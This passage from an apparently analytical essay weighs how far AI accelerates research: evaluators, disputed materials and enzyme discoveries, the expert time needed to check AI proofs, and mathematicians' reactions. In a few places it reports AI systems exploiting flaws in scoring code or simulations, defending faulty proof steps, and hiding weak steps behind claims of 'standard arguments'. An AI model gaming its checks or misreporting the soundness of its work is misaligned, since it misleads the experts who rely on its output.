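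Writing a good evaluator can take more expert effort than running the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes specialists who worked with AlphaEvolve over many months. They often realized what they had failed to specify only after seeing its output, and had to keep revising the goal until the system produced valid solutions.

An AI system can exploit flaws in the code that scores its results. Terence Tao, who tested AlphaEvolve with colleagues on dozens of mathematical problems, reported that it was good at finding such loopholes. For instance, if the code checks a condition only at selected points, a program can satisfy the condition there and violate it everywhere in between. Exact arithmetic, or a proof that the condition also holds between the points, would close that loophole.

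*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that this sort of search can work only in fields with evaluators, and names algorithms, proofs, code and the optimisation of compilers (programs that translate code for a machine) as good candidates. A biologist could write an evaluator that simulates a cell, but AlphaEvolve would then optimise for the simulation, including its mistakes.

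### Predicted crystals and the A-Lab dispute

Materials scientists rely on simulations to search for new crystals. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023) presented GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicts which arrangements of atoms are stable, meaning that breaking down into other known materials would not lower their energy.

GNoME proposed candidate materials, and a standard quantum-mechanical calculation tested whether each was stable. When GNoME worked from a candidate's full structure, more than 80% passed. When it had only the chemical composition, 33% passed, compared with about 1% in earlier work. The search produced 2.2 million structures, of which about 381,000 remained stable when the researchers also compared them with one another.

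Merchant and colleagues found that other scientists had independently made 736 of these 381,000 crystals, which supports the method. These figures don't give a success rate, because hardly anyone had tried to make the rest.

Critics questioned whether a crystal predicted to be stable counts as a new material. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found little evidence that any of the predicted compounds were new, credible and useful. Thousands contain scarce radioactive elements, and many are small variations on known compounds. The calculation measures energy, so a candidate can pass without being new, credible or useful.

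A robotic laboratory, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, then tried to make predicted materials (Szymanski and colleagues, 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*). The lab chose recipes with the help of AI, then mixed and heated powders. To identify the product, it recorded how the powder scattered X-rays, and software compared the pattern with the one expected from the prediction. If too little of the target had formed, the lab tried another recipe. According to the original paper, the A-Lab made 41 of 58 target compounds (71%) in 17 days.

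In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the laboratory's products and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They found that the software often interpreted the X-ray patterns badly. They also objected that the predictions gave every element its own fixed positions in the crystal, when elements often share positions at random. They estimated that two-thirds of the reported successes were probably disordered versions of the predicted compounds that chemists already knew.

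Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. The lab did run experiments around the clock without human help, whether or not its products were new.

If the critics are right, however, the 71% hit rate is weak evidence of discovery. The robots would have made a real powder each time, but the automatic check would have wrongly accepted all 41 as new materials. Chemists found the problems by examining the patterns themselves. If a laboratory made materials faster than experts could identify them, the delay would move from making materials to checking them.

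### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system

Critics disputed the A-Lab's result, whereas the argument over an enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September 2026 is mostly about who found the system and how.

Anthropic says in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) that its AI agents made the discovery with "only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists had asked Claude to search a DNA database for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to 20.

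One AI agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside an odd-looking enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. Such patterns interest biologists because CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing, also contains repeats. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues name the system ART in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, and report that infected cells make large amounts of RNA from the repeats, in distinct units.

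Nobody knows what ART does. The team has not shown that the enzyme is active, according to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, and ART lacks the genes that make the cutting proteins in CRISPR. Using ART for gene editing is therefore only a hope for now. Parts of the system were already known. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points to a 2021 paper that described such an enzyme in one virus and the non-coding region next to it. Anthropic says its contribution was to recognise the repeats, link them to a neighbouring gene and propose that the three parts form one system.

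Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen says that even this was not new. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says he found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA more than a year before the announcement. The group had used the same experimental data from 2022 that Anthropic says its AI found by itself. He had also uploaded drafts of his thesis and manuscripts to Claude, which led The Irish Times to examine the company's claim in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

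Mestre told CNN that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thinks information related to his research may have reached the model through its training, but finds it more plausible that people with prior knowledge guided the search more than the announcement suggests. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations.

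The available records cannot settle this. Yoon and colleagues use transcripts of the agents' work to show that Claude recognised the repeats by reading the DNA directly, but transcripts cannot show everything in its training that might have made the pattern seem worth pursuing. The effect of human expertise is equally hard to isolate. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin notes that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, who would know where to look.

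Other researchers can still check the finding, whoever made it first. They can look up the DNA and count the repeats, and they can test in the laboratory whether the enzyme does anything. If Mestre's group did reach the same result separately, that is further evidence that the pattern is real.

The search also shows how an unreliable system can produce a useful result. SMARTmania reports that Anthropic reran the whole search ten times. The agents nearly always found the same enzymes but never read the DNA next to them, so they missed the repeats in it. The best models recognised the pattern in at least 90% of trials when researchers gave them the sequence directly.

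Eleven runs with one success are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If the true rate were 1 in 11 and every run used about 210 million tokens, as the first did, a discovery of this kind would take about 2.3 billion tokens on average. A simple instruction to read the DNA beside every candidate might raise the rate considerably. The ten misses are also weak evidence that Claude had not memorised Mestre's result, because if it had, it would probably have looked for the repeats more often.

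The dispute may still affect how scientists use these tools. Mestre is winding down the projects he ran with Claude, and Finkelstein expects many researchers to hesitate to share unpublished work with an AI.

### Which fields have fast, trustworthy checks

Experimental fields differ widely in how soon a researcher can find out whether an AI's proposal is right, and even within a field, some questions may have no good test.

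| Question | Quickest useful check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does a program run faster? | Run it and compare the outputs | Whether it works on cases outside the tests |
| Does a DNA sequence contain a pattern? | Read the sequence | What the pattern does |
| What weather will the next few days bring? | Wait and compare the forecast with observations | How the forecast will do in rare extremes |
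| Does a protein bind to its target? | Measure binding, typically within weeks | Whether it works in the body |
| What shape does a protein have? | Compare the prediction with X-ray or microscope data | How the protein moves and what it does |
| Is a predicted crystal real and new? | Make it and have an expert analyse it | Whether it is useful |
| Does a drug help patients? | Clinical trials over several years | Rare or late side effects |
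| Is a new theory of particle physics right? | Experiments at a large collider, if one can reach the required energy | Whether another theory fits the same data |

AI with a low success rate can still be useful with the checks near the top, but those near the bottom allow too few attempts. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues expect AI to speed up science unevenly for this reason, with the greatest progress in fields where computers can check the results. They warn that without such checks, easily generated hypotheses will just move the backlog to the laboratory.

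Researchers can sometimes avoid a slow experiment by using existing records or a simulation. Hospital records can suggest that a treatment works, but they cannot establish cause without further assumptions, because patients who received the treatment may have differed from those who did not. Simulations allow researchers to change one factor at a time, but they only approximate the real process. Tomašev and colleagues would use simulations to filter candidates before an experiment but not to replace the experiment, partly because agents can exploit a simulation's flaws.

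The cost of a check can rise or fall over time. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, which made searches like Anthropic's possible. But the inflation-adjusted cost of drug development per approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years.

Better laboratory robots could make more measurements cheap, but delicate work that changes from one experiment to the next is hard to automate. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told CNN that robots are not close to handling the "fiddly one-off experimental tasks" that a good student does almost by instinct.

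## Experts who direct and check AI research

When no proof checker or quick experiment can test an AI's work, an expert has to judge it. Premise 3 is that experts can choose suitable problems and check the answers with less effort than doing the research themselves would take.

### What the expert does

An expert who works with AI has to choose a problem, direct the system, sort its output, check whatever looks promising and interpret the result. In The Transmitter's *How to collaborate with AI*, neuroscientists describe a project in which a computer did nearly all the sorting and much of the checking.

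A research team had recordings of how cells in the visual cortex of mice respond to the orientation of what the animals see. The standard equation gives each cell a smooth, bell-shaped response, but it could not reproduce the complexity of the activity across the population. The team wrote a program that scored any proposed equation by how well it fitted the recordings. A language model then proposed equations and used their scores and plots of their errors to propose new ones. It tried a few hundred equations in 45 minutes, for $8.25. The best one allowed a sharp peak where the standard curve is rounded, and it matched the population's activity almost perfectly.

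The researchers chose the question, the data and the scoring method, and they recognised why the answer mattered. They could also explain the answer mathematically, since smooth curves cannot produce activity that complex. A program scored the equations, so the failed ones took almost none of the researchers' time. Most research has no such program, so experts have to read the failures too.

### The break-even success rate

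Suppose that setting up one attempt and checking the answer takes an expert h hours, that doing the work alone would take D hours, and that a share p of attempts succeed. At 1/p attempts per correct answer, the expert spends h/p hours on average. The AI saves time if that is less than D, which means:

p > h / D

With h = 2 and D = 40, the break-even success rate is 5%. At a 10% success rate, a correct answer takes the expert 20 hours on average instead of 40. At 2% it takes 100 hours, and the expert would be faster working alone.

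This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the expert never misses an error. Without independence, the break-even rate is still the same for an expert who tries the AI once and does the work alone if it fails. That expert spends h + (1 − p) × D hours on average, which is less than D when p > h/D.

The saving is much smaller, though. At a 20% success rate, one attempt lowers the average from 40 hours to 34, while repeating independent attempts until one succeeds would lower it to 10. Astra solved a few Erdős problems almost every time but never solved most of them, so retrying it on the same problem would often waste an expert's effort.

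Missed errors can raise the break-even rate a great deal. Suppose the expert overlooks a share f of wrong answers, and each of these wastes L hours before someone discovers it, on top of the time needed to redo the work. For a single attempt, the condition becomes:

p > (h + f × L) / (D + f × L)

The table applies both formulas to a task with two hours of setting up and checking.

| Time to do the work alone | Break-even rate if the expert misses no errors | Break-even rate if the expert misses a tenth of wrong answers and each wastes 100 hours |
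|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 50% | 86% |
| 40 hours | 5% | 24% |
| 400 hours | 0.5% | 3% |

An unreliable AI is therefore most useful on long tasks whose answers are quick to check. But longer work usually takes longer to check. If a proof would take an expert 400 hours to write and takes 40 hours to read, the AI must succeed 10% of the time for the expert to break even on time, even if the expert catches every error.

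### Aletheia's 700 Erdős problems

The formula can be compared with the measured success rate of Aletheia, Google DeepMind's research agent. One part of Aletheia proposes a solution, another checks it for errors and a third revises it, until the checker accepts the answer or the system reaches its limit on attempts. In December 2025, DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems then listed as open.

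According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*, people could clearly judge 200 of Aletheia's answers. They found 137 (68.5%) wrong. Another 50 (25%) were correct, but Aletheia had reinterpreted the question in a way that made it trivial. The other 13 (6.5%) correctly answered the question Erdős had asked.

An expert would have to judge about 15 answers to find a useful one. At two hours each, this would take 31 hours, so Aletheia would save time on problems that take an expert longer than that to solve. Some of the 13 useful answers served only as references. The DeepMind team's paper on the Erdős problems counts five seemingly new solutions and eight already in the literature, while *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) credits Aletheia with solving four open problems. If five were new, finding each one would take 40 readings,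 or 80 hours at the same pace. DeepMind's researchers describe the problems Aletheia solved as rather elementary.

Sorting the answers first could save time, because a specialist can often see quickly that an answer does not address the question. If 15 minutes per answer were enough to discard half of the 200, and the others each took two more hours, the work would take 250 hours instead of 400. Each useful answer would then take 19 hours of specialist time.

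Experts can also raise the success rate by directing the system well. DeepMind's researchers worked with specialists on 18 problems in computer science, physics and economics, and recommend treating the model as a capable but error-prone junior colleague. They split large questions into small parts that they could verify. They asked for a proof or a disproof, because a model told to prove a conjecture tends to support it even if it is false. When they found a mistake, a specific hint often led to a correct solution on the next attempt. For a calculation about radiation from cosmic strings, the model wrote programs that tested its formulas numerically, which eliminated over 80% of roughly 600 candidates early.

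The researchers consider the model especially good at connecting distant fields. For one paper in arithmetic geometry, Aletheia used methods from a subfield that the project's human authors did not know. Such an idea may be the most valuable kind of help, but it also takes the most work to check, since the expert has to learn the subfield or find a colleague who knows it.

### First Proof's three rounds

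First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI on research problems that its contributors have solved but not published. In the informal first round, in February 2026, the organisers released ten problems, gave anyone a week to try them and did not grade the answers.

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) estimates that at least five of its model's ten proofs were probably correct. OpenAI staff had sometimes suggested strategies for the model to retry, asked for clearer proofs after experts commented, and picked the best of several attempts. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's solutions. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos, who believed they had solved two of the problems with AI, give "One prompt isn't enough" as their first lesson in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*.

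The organisers ran the later tests themselves, with no human helping the AI. They recruited experts to grade the solutions without knowing which system had written each one.

| Round | Who judged the solutions | Best results out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | No formal panel | OpenAI's internal model about 5, Aletheia 6 |
| June 2026 | 30 referees, two or three per solution | ProofCouncil 7, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro 5 |
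| October 2026 | 30 referees | ProofCouncil 9, GPT-6 Astra 7 |

ProofCouncil is a program by an academic team that calls several commercial models many times on each problem. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the best system in June answered "six or seven" problems correctly, but First Proof (2026) states that ProofCouncil's nine correct answers in October were two more than before. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the two rounds into one success rate because both the problems and the scoring changed. The rise is still large, and the October problems allowed proofs of up to 12 pages instead of eight.

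The cost of running OpenAI's model on the ten problems also fell, from $117 in June to $36 in October, or about $5 per correct solution. The number of referees stayed at 30, and by October their time was almost certainly the main expense of finding out which of the model's answers were right.

The June round gives rough values for the break-even formula. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-day meeting at which the referees graded 39 solutions, with at least two reports on each. If they did all their reading there, a report took at most about three-quarters of a working day on average. The contributors also recorded how long they had taken to solve the problems themselves.

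A group of three mathematicians took four to five weeks to answer a question about stochastic equations. If checking an AI's answer takes three-quarters of a day, the average, AI would break even on expert time for that question if it were right 3% to 4% of the time. For a lattice problem that took several months, the break-even rate is 1% or less. The mathematicians who posed a topology problem answered it in three or four hours. If checking an AI's answer to that problem also took three-quarters of a day, AI could not save any expert time on it, even if it were always right.

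ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's success rate of 50% was far above the break-even rate for the longer problems. But somebody had already solved each problem, which gave these referees an advantage that researchers lack. The contributors also chose problems they knew had short proofs. On FrontierMath Erdős, where nobody knew whether a short proof existed, Astra solved 2 of 68 conjectures, compared with 7 of the 10 contributed problems. The gap is partly because Astra had to write the proofs in Lean and partly because the conjectures were harder. An expert who can tell which open problems an AI can solve could therefore save far more time than one who only reads proofs carefully.

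The October round also deducted points for incorrect solutions, but gave zero for leaving a problem blank or marking a result as partial. This scoring reflects the hours a reader spends on a wrong proof.

Replacing the referees with AI would save experts that work, but a "pass" would no longer mean that experts had accepted the proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Ansatz passed all ten June problems. A model judged nine of the solutions complete, and the tenth was only a partial answer. AI judges often accept wrong proofs, so Ansatz's ten passes are not comparable with ProofCouncil's seven.

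### Tools that save the expert's time

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind system for mathematicians who want to direct research as it proceeds. In the paper's example, a mathematician uploads a paper on the moving-sofa problem, which is to find the largest shape that can fit around a corner in a corridor, and wants an upper limit on the size for variants of the problem. An AI coordinator asks which variant to study and what kind of limit would be useful, then proposes goals. Other agents start work only after the user has corrected and approved the goals.

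The agents then search the literature, write a program and run a large computation, partly in parallel. AI reviewers examine the results. If they cannot settle a step, the system highlights it in the margin of a draft paper so that the mathematician knows where to look. The system also records failed approaches so that the user doesn't repeat them.

Early users solved open problems with the system and found references they had overlooked. It scored 48% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with known answers. That was the best score of any system evaluated by May 2026, but it is weak evidence of how many hours users saved. The proofs are informal, so highlighting steps helps only if the AI reviewers pick the right ones.

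*Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026) describes a method intended to limit what experts have to read in sciences outside mathematics. An AI agent writes a scientific argument in Lean and lists every assumption it makes about the world. Lean checks that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, and a scientist decides whether the assumptions are reasonable and whether the conclusion answers the original question.

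In one test, two AI agents each attempted four simple tasks, such as predicting how fast a cup of coffee cools and estimating the number of fish in a lake. Both got all four right. Across the eight runs, the proof checker Lean checked 130 versions of the agents' arguments, and a scientist reviewed 27. The scientist had to read 292 of the 2,277 lines in the final arguments, or 13%.

The saving depends on how hard the assumptions are to judge. Anyone can assess a claim about the temperature of a room, but a model of how a tumour grows may contain one doubtful assumption that takes a specialist longer to evaluate than the rest of the argument. Data never prove a theory the way axioms prove a theorem, so Medvedev and colleagues can formalise an inference from data to theory only by adding assumptions about probability, which someone has to defend.

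### Finding flaws in economics papers

An AI could also reduce the expert's work by checking arguments itself. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) tested this on four published economics papers with errors he had helped identify or correct. The hardest was Jean Tirole's 1985 paper on asset bubbles, which has more than 2,000 citations. An error in one of its propositions went uncorrected for over 40 years.

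Toda asked Gemini, Claude, ChatGPT and a paid reviewing service called Refine whether Tirole's proof was correct. None found the real error at first. Gemini and Claude endorsed the proof, Refine raised only minor points, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro judged the result correct but reported a gap elsewhere in the proof. When Toda pointed to the faulty step, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro agreed that it did not follow, and after several more prompts it produced a complete counterexample that differed from the one Toda had published. He had switched off its web search and memory, so it probably did not copy the published correction.

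Gemini was much less useful. It defended the faulty step through several rounds of questions and conceded only when Toda uploaded his own paper.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did better on the other papers. It needed only Toda's opening question to find the errors in two proofs, and it repaired one of them in a way he considers more elegant than his own published repair. On the fourth paper, it correctly objected to the paper's use of the word "bubble", though Toda's question had already drawn attention to the definition. Corrections or critiques of these three papers had been public for some time, so they may have been in the model's training data.

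Toda concludes that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but cannot yet be trusted to find a deep one. The Tirole case supports this conclusion. Toda could steer the models because he had already spent time researching that proof, and an economist without that knowledge would have been falsely assured that it was correct.

All four papers Toda tested contained errors, so a model that objected to every paper would have looked excellent. His results therefore cannot show how often the models raise false alarms or give up a sound argument when an expert challenges it. If they did so often, the expert would have to investigate many flaws that don't exist.

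### Checking an interpretation

Mathematicians and economic theorists can at least check an argument line by line. But much of science depends on interpretation, and competent people can accept the same data and still disagree about what they mean.

Kosmos, an AI scientist that Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues presented in 2025, shows how much harder it is for AI to interpret findings than to analyse data or review literature. It reads papers and analyses data for hours, then writes a report that cites its code and sources. Scientists checked 102 statements from its reports and judged 79.4% accurate. The figure was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for statements about the literature, but only 57.9% for statements that combined findings into an interpretation.

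Interpretations are the least accurate statements and also the hardest to check. A scientist can rerun the code behind a number or open the paper behind a citation, but properly testing an interpretation may require a new experiment. Yet interpretations usually make a report worth reading. If a conclusion rests on three interpretations and each is independently right 57.9% of the time, the chance that all three are right is only 19%.

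Kosmos can still save time if scientists use its data analysis and treat its interpretations as suggestions. Experts then decide what the results mean, as in the neuroscience project, where the researchers themselves worked out why a sharp peak mattered.

### Novices and agents without an expert

If the expert's judgement accounts for much of the success, the same tools should help novices less. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of biology tasks and assigned them to work with language models or with the internet alone.

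Only 5.2% of the participants with language models (four people) completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the control group (five people). This difference could easily be due to chance. The participants with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. That difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

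The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may give better instructions. It also tested manual skill, which a chatbot cannot supply. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Even so, novices with AI did not come close to working like trained biologists, and it is hard for a novice to notice when a model's advice is wrong.

Kirgis and colleagues removed the expert from most of the process. In two case studies from July 2026, they gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The team repeated one study with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

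Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and authors may judge an AI agent harshly when it answers their own research question differently. But the agents failed at the part of research that the neuroscientists chose to do themselves.

### Errors that experts overlook

One objection to premise 3 is that experts will trust fluent work too readily. For example, OpenAI first believed that its February proof of First Proof's second problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. The error might have gone unnoticed without this outside scrutiny.

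AI proofs can mislead readers in ways that make such mistakes likely. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the systems tended to write out routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. Some solutions claimed that a crucial step followed from "standard arguments", or cited papers that did not contain the needed result. A reader who judges such a proof by sampling a few passages will mostly see the careful parts.

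*Theorist Toolbox* describes the same difficulty in economic theory. Its author tried three ways of using AI on one problem, and the most polished output had been checked the least. In another version, one model attacked another's work. The result looked less finished, but the attacking model caught three false claims. This was one person's experience with one problem, and the author does not vouch for the mathematics.

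Experts also disagree when they check the same solution. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the June referee reports to test automatic checkers. Its dataset keeps 16 of the 39 solutions, leaving out those from one error-prone system and any on which the referees disagreed. The referees must therefore have disagreed about at least 13. Some of these disagreements may have been mild, as when one referee found no real flaws in a solution and another asked for clearer wording. But a researcher working alone would get only one of those opinions.

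The problem could grow as AI takes on harder questions. Hindustan Times reports that the latest papers from AI companies are almost impossible for human readers to understand. If a proof takes months to understand, h approaches or even exceeds D, and premise 3 fails unless the proof is also written in Lean.

Unaided human review is not very reliable either. All four papers Toda examined had passed peer review despite their errors, and he suspects that few referees in economic theory read the proofs at all. He thinks a competent person using a leading model would do better than a typical referee. DeepMind's model found a serious flaw that human reviewers had missed in a cryptography paper, and independent experts confirmed the finding.

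AI therefore needs a higher success rate when experts miss some of its errors, and how much higher depends on the task. In the earlier example, missing a tenth of the errors raised the break-even rate for a 40-hour task from 5% to 24%. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's 50% success rate in June would still be high enough, but Aletheia's 6.5% would not. Experts have to check the work of a system with a low success rate much more carefully, because nearly everything they read is wrong.

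### How delegation could weaken training

Another objection is that delegating research to AI will leave fewer people able to check it, because experts learned to recognise bad arguments by making and correcting their own. The problems in First Proof are close to the work on which mathematicians train. One contributor estimated that a strong third- or fourth-year graduate student would need two or three weeks to solve his problem. Another expected a good student who knew his earlier proof to solve a related problem fairly quickly, and three of the four AI systems solved it by adapting that proof. In *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, Roberts reports alarm among mathematicians that AI may make graduate study less valuable.

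The break-even formula leaves out what people learn from the work, because it counts every hour a person works only as time lost. Suppose a 40-hour problem also gives a student training worth 30 hours of work. Handing the problem to an AI then saves the equivalent of only ten hours, and if setup and checking take two hours, the break-even rate rises from 5% to 20%. For an experienced researcher who would learn little from the problem, the rate stays near 5%. A supervisor could sensibly use AI for a task and still ask a student to do it unaided.

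Checking AI's work may be good training, because a student who has to find the gap in a plausible proof gets practice that a polished textbook does not offer. But Toda's experiment suggests that finding a deep flaw requires someone who already suspects where it is, and it is unclear whether people can develop that suspicion without doing similar work themselves. Medvedev and colleagues expect future researchers to need to understand their subject well enough to judge an AI's assumptions, and to be fluent in a language such as Lean.

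Today's experts trained before these tools existed, so any loss of skill would take years to appear. The possibility of such a loss is a weak reason to doubt that AI can speed up research this decade, but a stronger reason to doubt that the gain would last in fields that continue to depend on expert judgement.

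## Few users or many: how results spread and when wide use does harm

Few people have the expertise to direct an AI's research and check its answers. Premise 4 is that a few are enough, because everyone else can use what they find.

### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting is the clearest working example of how results from a few users can reach many people. A small number of centres run global forecasting models, and farmers, airlines and anyone with a phone can use the output. Traditional models use the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move. AI models are trained on decades of past weather and predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one.

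The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running an AI model, AIFS, on 25 February 2025, alongside its physics-based model, IFS. At the launch, ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% on some measures and said that a forecast used about a thousandth of the energy. In July 2025 it added an ensemble version, which makes many forecasts to show the range of likely outcomes. A later ECMWF newsletter reported that AIFS's errors in medium-range forecasts were typically 5% to 15% smaller than those of IFS. Its rain forecasts were about 10% better, which means they could look half a day to a day further ahead with the same accuracy as those of IFS.

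The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) followed in December 2025 with a model called AIGFS. According to NOAA's *Change Log*, the model's developers started from Google DeepMind's GraphCast and trained it further on NOAA's own data. Carrier Management (2026) reports that a 16-day forecast took about 40 minutes and used 0.3% of the computing that NOAA's physics-based model needs. NOAA also runs an ensemble of 31 AI forecasts and combines it with its physics-based ensemble. In early tests the combination consistently beat either ensemble alone, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025).

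Both centres' AI models predict the path of a tropical cyclone better than the physics-based models do, but they are less accurate about its strength. AIFS tends to forecast storms that are too weak. NOAA (2025) found that AIGFS was significantly better at tracks five to six days ahead in the North Atlantic and north-western Pacific, and somewhat worse at intensity. A coastal city that relied on either model alone might know earlier that a hurricane was coming but prepare for the wrong wind speed.

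The weakness may be temporary. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* presents a prototype that adjusts the storm strengths AIFS predicts, with Hurricane Fausto in July 2026 as an example. ECMWF has not yet trained it on ensemble forecasts, which would show how uncertain the predicted strength is. Another AI model, WeatherNext Cyclones, was trained on a database of historical cyclones as well as general weather data. According to the abstract quoted in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*, its predictions of track, intensity and size had an average lead-time advantage of a day or more over leading operational models for storms from 2023 to 2025.

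AI weather forecasting still depends on older, physics-based methods. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) explains that most AI forecasting models learn from ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather and rely on the physics-based system's analysis of current conditions. A centre that shut down its physics-based system would need another source for that analysis.

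These results strongly support premise 4 but provide little evidence about premise 1, because the AI models are dependable and nobody has to discard 99 forecasts to find a good one. Weather results also spread unusually easily. An AI forecast has the same form as a conventional one, so an airline can use it without changing its procedures. Forecasters also learn within days whether a prediction was right, and they have tracked their accuracy for decades.

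### Which stages a result can skip

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor divide the effect of a new technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces new AI methods, such as a better language model. Innovation turns those methods into products for particular jobs. Diffusion is the spread of those products as people learn to use them and organisations change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be slow even if invention is fast. One reason is that many careless uses of AI have failed badly, so companies that value their reputation move slowly where mistakes have serious consequences.

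People can use a scientific result without adopting the AI tool that helped produce it, but the result may still have to be developed into a product and widely adopted. If a laboratory used AI to find a better battery material, buyers of the battery would never need the AI. A manufacturer would still have to work out how to make the material cheaply and build a factory, and carmakers would have to redesign their cars around the new battery.

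How much remains to be done therefore depends on the kind of result.

| Result | What other people can skip | What they still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | Running the model and understanding how it works | Decide whether to act on it |
| Predicted protein structure | Running AlphaFold | Judge its confidence scores and test the parts that matter |
| Proof checked in Lean | Finding the proof and checking each step | Confirm what it proves and learn what its ideas are good for |
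| Drug candidate | Running the design software | Trials, approval, manufacture and prescribing |

A weather forecast needs almost no further work before people can use it, because governments, broadcasters and airlines built the system for using forecasts long before AI. A new theorem usually goes first to other mathematicians, who have to trust it, understand it and build on it.

### How mathematicians responded in autumn 2026

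Many mathematicians objected to the way AI companies were producing and publishing theorems, even though the proof checker Lean should make a theorem one of the easiest results to trust. More than 150 professors signed the Leiden Declaration in June 2026. The Straits Times' *Mathematicians say ‘don't believe hype’ on AI capabilities* reports that they worry companies have a commercial incentive to exaggerate, and that plausible but incorrect proofs are hard for people to verify. A much larger protest followed OpenAI's 8 September announcement about the Navier–Stokes equations.

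Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Terence Tao posted on his blog. They accept that AI can now solve major problems but regard solving problems as a means to understanding. Mathematicians traditionally spend years discussing and simplifying a new proof until students can learn it from a textbook. The medallists argue that AI companies announce solutions too quickly for anyone to isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work, and that those ideas will come to nothing unless mathematicians are willing to develop them. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week.

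If the medallists are right, a few AI users can produce correct theorems for everyone, but each theorem has limited use until other people have worked through it. That work takes time from the community whose research AI is supposed to accelerate.

The Association for Human Mathematics (2026), which announced its founding the day after the declaration, went further. It aims to protect mathematics from AI companies, and its members promise not to work with commercial AI companies or publish mathematical text that an AI wrote. According to its *Members* page, it had 808 members in early October 2026, and 532 of them had also promised not to use AI in their own research.

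These promises mostly concern AI tools. None forbids members to use a theorem that an AI proved, so a member who refuses to use ChatGPT could still cite the disproof of the unit distance conjecture and build on it. But the promise not to advise AI companies could slow the spread of results, because the companies need outside experts to review their proofs. The day after OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, the association's *Statements* (2026) denied that the release had advanced mathematics and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

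Other mathematicians chose to negotiate. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that a model it had begun training on 28 August had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, and that an independent group would advise on releasing the results. The nine-member group (AGMAI) formed after OpenAI approached some of its members about an advisory board. One member, Hairer (2026), says in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the group is independent of the AI companies and that its members are unpaid. He had also signed the medallists' declaration. The group can only advise, and according to AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, companies remain responsible for their own decisions.

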